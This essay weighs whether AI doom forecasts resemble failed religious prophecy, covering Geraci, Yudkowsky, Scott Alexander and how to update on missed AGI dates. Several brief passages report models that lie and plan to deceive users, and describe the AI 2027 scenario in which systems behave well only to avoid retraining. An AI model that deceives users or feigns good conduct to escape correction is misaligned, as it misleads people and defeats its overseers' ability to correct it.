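Scholars of religion were comparing AI forecasts with apocalyptic belief well before the 2020s. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism in popular books about robots and AI. The writers feel alienated from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and expect people to be transformed so they can live in it. His main examples were Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who expect people to escape death by copying their minds into machines. Both present this future as the inevitable result of evolution rather than of God's plan.

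In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci said that apocalyptic beliefs about AI shape public debate and research funding "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions". He explained why the forecasts appeal to people but left open whether they would come true.

Later critics have used the comparison to dismiss the forecasts. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarises a talk by Maciej Cegłowski, who calls the fear of superintelligence "Religion 2.0" and complains that nobody can test it by experiment. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) describes six stages in religious predictions of the end of the world: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot finds all six in warnings about AI and concludes that policymakers should give the warnings less weight.

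Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, extend the comparison to company leaders. They argue that "AI prophets" such as Sam Altman gain authority by re-enacting, probably without realising it, the role of the biblical prophets who offered guidance in a crisis. They also cite the philosopher Alice Crary, who wants to show believers in longtermism the dangers of their outlook, which treats protecting the far future as a moral priority.

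Journalists have mostly borrowed the vocabulary of prophecy. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) gave Daniel Kokotajlo that title on air. Kokotajlo replied that *AI 2027* was one scenario among many, that he already thought 2028 more likely, and that he might be wrong about everything. Eight months later, the magazine *Inc* reported in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) that he had predicted the world would end in April 2027. That is wrong even as a summary of the scenario. Kokotajlo had told Douthat that the story splits into two endings in the third quarter of 2027, so humanity is still alive in April.

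### How much a resemblance proves

The critics' best argument is that people raised on stories of doom and salvation may find a new one convincing even when the evidence is poor. Forecasters who hope to live forever also have a reason to believe in an early date. Predictions of the apocalypse also have a terrible record. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates, all of which have failed or are still to come. If 200 had failed and an AI date were the next on the list, Laplace's rule would give it about a 0.5% chance of being right.

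A user of the forum LessWrong made this argument about the singularity, saying that beliefs in the coming of a new world had a success rate of 0%. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. The "outside view" means judging a case by how similar cases turned out, without considering its details. Yudkowsky accepted that this works for homework. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which they said was usual for them. They should have predicted one day. But the outside view works there because each essay is much like the last.

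Yudkowsky argued that nobody has a comparable set of cases for AI that improves itself, so people choose whichever set supports what they already believe. The economist Robin Hanson compared AI with the arrival of farming and industry. The economy doubled about every 860 years under farming and came to double every 15 years under industry, and he extrapolated that the next change would bring a doubling time of one to two weeks. Yudkowsky preferred a comparison with the origin of life. The LessWrong user in effect compared AI with the Book of Daniel, and each comparison gives a different forecast.

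Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion. In *Parsing The Parable*, he had already written that outside views and detailed reasoning are both valuable, usually about equally.

Yudkowsky is right that the answer to whether AI will transform the world depends largely on which comparison is chosen. His argument is much weaker as a defence of predicted dates, because dozens of AI dates have now passed and some forecasters have long records on nearly the same question. Elon Musk's promises about self-driving cars are quite like the students' essays, and anyone could have made better predictions by checking how late his earlier ones had been.

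Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas about human extinction, accepts much of the religious comparison. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, he traces the idea of a perfected intelligence that ends humanity back to ancient and medieval theology. He thinks this inheritance can distort how people think about AI, but he denies that it makes the danger unreal. He also distinguishes apocalypse, which completes a moral order, from extinction, which leaves a universe with nobody to care about morality. That distinction separates many safety researchers from Kurzweil, although some of those researchers also hope for a utopia if all goes well.

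The resemblance is evidence against a forecast only if false forecasts show it more often than true ones. Suppose 90% of false forecasts of enormous change follow Thelot's pattern, and 60% of true ones do. Someone who gave an AI forecast a 20% chance should then lower it to about 14%. In *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author is 95% sure that AI predictions parallel religious ones and that this should reduce their credibility, but does not know by how much.

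Thelot's pattern is probably too broad for a match to count much against a forecast. One of Thelot's own examples is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last moment, and an astronomer who warned of a real asteroid would fit most of the stages. The comparison also fits people on the other side of the AI debate. The investor Marc Andreessen has called people who fear AI a "cult", according to The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, which adds that the backlash against them is becoming a religion of its own. The Social Science Research Council's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) points out that Andreessen's manifesto for technology reads like a creed, with lines that begin "we believe". If both sides sound religious, that resemblance doesn't help decide which is right.

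### Warnings that come too early

Scott Alexander defends repeated warnings in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a doctor who warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient then stops listening, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had said only that each dose might be unsafe, and the risk rose with each increase.

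Alexander also says a warner should lose more trust after a safe step if they had called disaster likely. Suppose that under one theory each step has a 2% chance of disaster, under another it has none, and the two start out equally plausible. Three safe steps lower the first theory's probability only from 50% to 48.5%. If the chance under that theory were 98%, one safe step would cut the theory's probability to about 2%. He adds that the defence fails where nothing makes the risk grow, as with a pundit who announces before every election that the winners will abolish democracy.

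This is a good defence of cautious warnings, but it doesn't defend confident ones. It also assumes that AI must eventually become dangerous. Alexander supports that assumption by saying it would be surprising if AI in 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists. Few people would disagree, but the critics who talk about religion mainly dispute the prediction of human extinction, which needs a separate argument.

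### Six features of a failed prophecy

Comparing how people behave is more useful than comparing how their forecasts sound. Festinger and colleagues' conditions and other researchers' observations of religious groups suggest six features to check.

Some AI forecasters have made commitments that are hard to undo. In February 2024, according to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, because he put the chance of AGI by then at 50%. He later moved his median back by more than three years despite his plans. Others have built careers on the danger. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) describes Nate Soares and Dan Hendrycks, who both run organisations devoted to preventing AI from wiping out humanity. But such a career depends on AI being dangerous at some point, not in a particular year, so a missed date undermines it much less than the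 failed flood prophecy undermined Charles Laughead's sacrifices. These few public cases are little evidence of how many people in AI have staked as much.

Social support is the closest match. Geraci describes transhumanist organisations that had Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky among their directors, and Eli Lifland thinks he once adopted an earlier date partly because of the people around him. However, the same circle also contributed to a later forecast. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, and said his main reason was an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, had been developing.

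Few AI forecasts give a date that would undeniably prove them wrong if it passed. Kurzweil's 2029 forecast comes close, because he has bet on it under written rules. A forecast that gives its most likely year only a 20% chance does not come close, and neither does "AGI soon". The comparison with failed prophecy breaks down here, but that doesn't always reflect well on the forecasters, because vague wording protects bad forecasts as well as honest ones.

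The field also has no authority that is beyond question. Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns" comes closest. Geraci reports that Kurzweil blames doubt on a failure to see that history is exponential, which makes it easy to dismiss critics without answering them. Yudkowsky has also received a lot of deference, but Hanson disputed his reasoning directly below Yudkowsky's own essay, and *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* appeared on a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write.

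AI forecasters and companies do reinterpret milestones. OpenAI, for example, first described its research "intern" as "autonomous" and later as working "under human direction". But religious groups can also say that a prophecy was fulfilled in a way no one could see, which AI forecasters and companies mostly can't. Melton describes the Universal Link, a network whose members expected Christ to reveal himself through "nuclear evolution" by Christmas 1967. When nothing visible happened, some decided that a great release of spiritual energy had taken place. A company that says AGI has already arrived is making a similar claim, but outsiders can test it by giving the company's system a job.

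There is no good evidence that AI communities recruit harder after a date fails, and even religious groups have rarely done so. Soares said "We've run out of time" in 2025, before any of the *AI 2027* dates was due, and Kokotajlo's group called for a pause in November 2026, when its members thought AI was ahead of schedule. Both were campaigning because they thought the event was close, as anyone who believed a warning would, whether or not it was sound.

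The comparison with failed prophecy can't be used to predict that AI forecasters will harden their beliefs when a date passes, because the famous study behind that expectation is too unreliable.

No published study seems to have followed an AI community through a missed date the way Balch and colleagues followed Jensen's sect. The end of 2027 is a good opportunity to do this. Researchers could ask people now for their predicted dates, their confidence in the general thesis and what they have given up because of it, then ask again in 2028. They would also need a comparison group of people who follow AI closely but expect no milestone in 2027, because news about AI will change everyone's opinions in the meantime. Records of donations, event attendance and new members would show whether recruiting had changed.

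### Where AI forecasting differs

AI forecasters and their critics can compare test results, revenue and the speed of research with a forecast years before its final date. A prophecy of a flood on 21 December offers no such intermediate evidence. The availability of early evidence also weakens Cegłowski's complaint about experiments. Kokotajlo told Douthat that current models sometimes say things they know are false and even plan how to deceive the user. Researchers can study this behaviour without waiting for superintelligence. Such experiments test only parts of the argument, though, because a model that lies about its work is still far from one that could defeat humanity.

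Some predicted AI milestones do arrive. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion thirty years later than predicted, while the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped a mathematician find in November 2026 came about nine years before Metaculus's central estimate. None of the twenty predictions made by Jensen's sect came true. The AI successes make it unreasonable to treat every AI forecast as another failed prophecy, but, as Deep Blue's case showed, they are weak support for the most extreme forecasts.

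People in AI also disagree in public about what they expect. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) groups them as "transformationalists" because they share a belief that AGI is on the horizon, but notes that they argue about when and how it will come and whether it will be a blessing or a curse. In January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who work on the same model, had median forecasts four years apart. Kokotajlo's median has moved both earlier and later, whereas Jensen and his assistant only had to replace dates that had failed.

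Finally, outsiders judge the results, and many of them hold rival theories. Most contributors to *IEEE Spectrum*'s 2008 special report on the singularity doubted the idea. According to Geraci, almost all of them thought a computer equal to the human brain was centuries away. By 2023, AI researchers' average forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, so the sceptics of 2008 now look far too cautious.

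Financial results are a less reliable test. Investors can stop funding a company that misses its dates, as Ford and GM eventually did with their own self-driving projects, but they can also profit while other people still believe the predictions. In Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?*, Geraci says that the fantasy made little money twenty years ago, whereas Altman now has "a financial incentive" to say that AGI is near. An executive with that incentive may repeat a failed prediction without any religious feeling or cognitive dissonance.

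### What would count against "it is coming"

AI communities can probably survive a failed date, as Melton thought religious groups usually do. *Making AI Inevitable* traces today's belief in AGI to the singularitarian movement, which it says went out of fashion but still shapes how experts think about the future. AI Futures Project explicitly separates its dates from its broader claims. After moving the dates in January 2026, it listed what its members had believed in April 2025 and still believed, beginning with the claim that AGI and superintelligence "will eventually be built".

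Years without AGI can weaken the claim that it will eventually arrive, though no single year can refute it. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in the next twenty years, a 30% chance of arriving later and a 10% chance of never arriving. After twenty years without it, the chance that it will ever arrive has dropped from 90% to 75%. If the forecaster had put 88% on the first twenty years and only 2% on later ones, the same 90% would have dropped to 17%. People who are sure that AGI will arrive, and soon, should therefore lose most of their confidence that it will ever arrive if it doesn't come in that time. Those who say afterwards that they always allowed for a long wait should be able to point to the probability they gave it.

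Other observations would count against the forecasts sooner. AI capabilities might level off for a long time while spending on them kept rising. Or AI might do most of the work of AI research without speeding up progress, which would count against an intelligence explosion in particular. Forecasters could say in advance how many years of either would change their minds.

The thesis that advanced AI will probably kill everyone is harder to test. *Against Doom and Pause AI* complains that believers in doom have "seemingly" not changed any of their opinions as AI has changed. This is an impression without figures, but it points to a real difficulty. In *AI 2027*, dangerous systems behave well because they know they would otherwise face retraining, so good behaviour looks the same as successful deception. Good behaviour should still count as some evidence of safety. If deceptive systems would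 sometimes slip up, as Kokotajlo says today's models do, a long period without slips from more capable systems would favour the view that they are safe, though only slightly if their ability to hide had improved just as fast.

A forecast of disaster can also fail because people acted on it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that fear of the singularity could become strong enough to redirect AI development, and might prevent the singularity. Dorothy Martin's followers gave a similar explanation when they said that God had called off the flood because of the light they had spread, but nobody could check that claim. If AI forecasters say that their warnings prevented a catastrophe, they should be able to name the law, treaty or cancelled project that did it, and show that it was early and restrictive enough to matter. They would also need evidence that the catastrophe would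 otherwise have happened.
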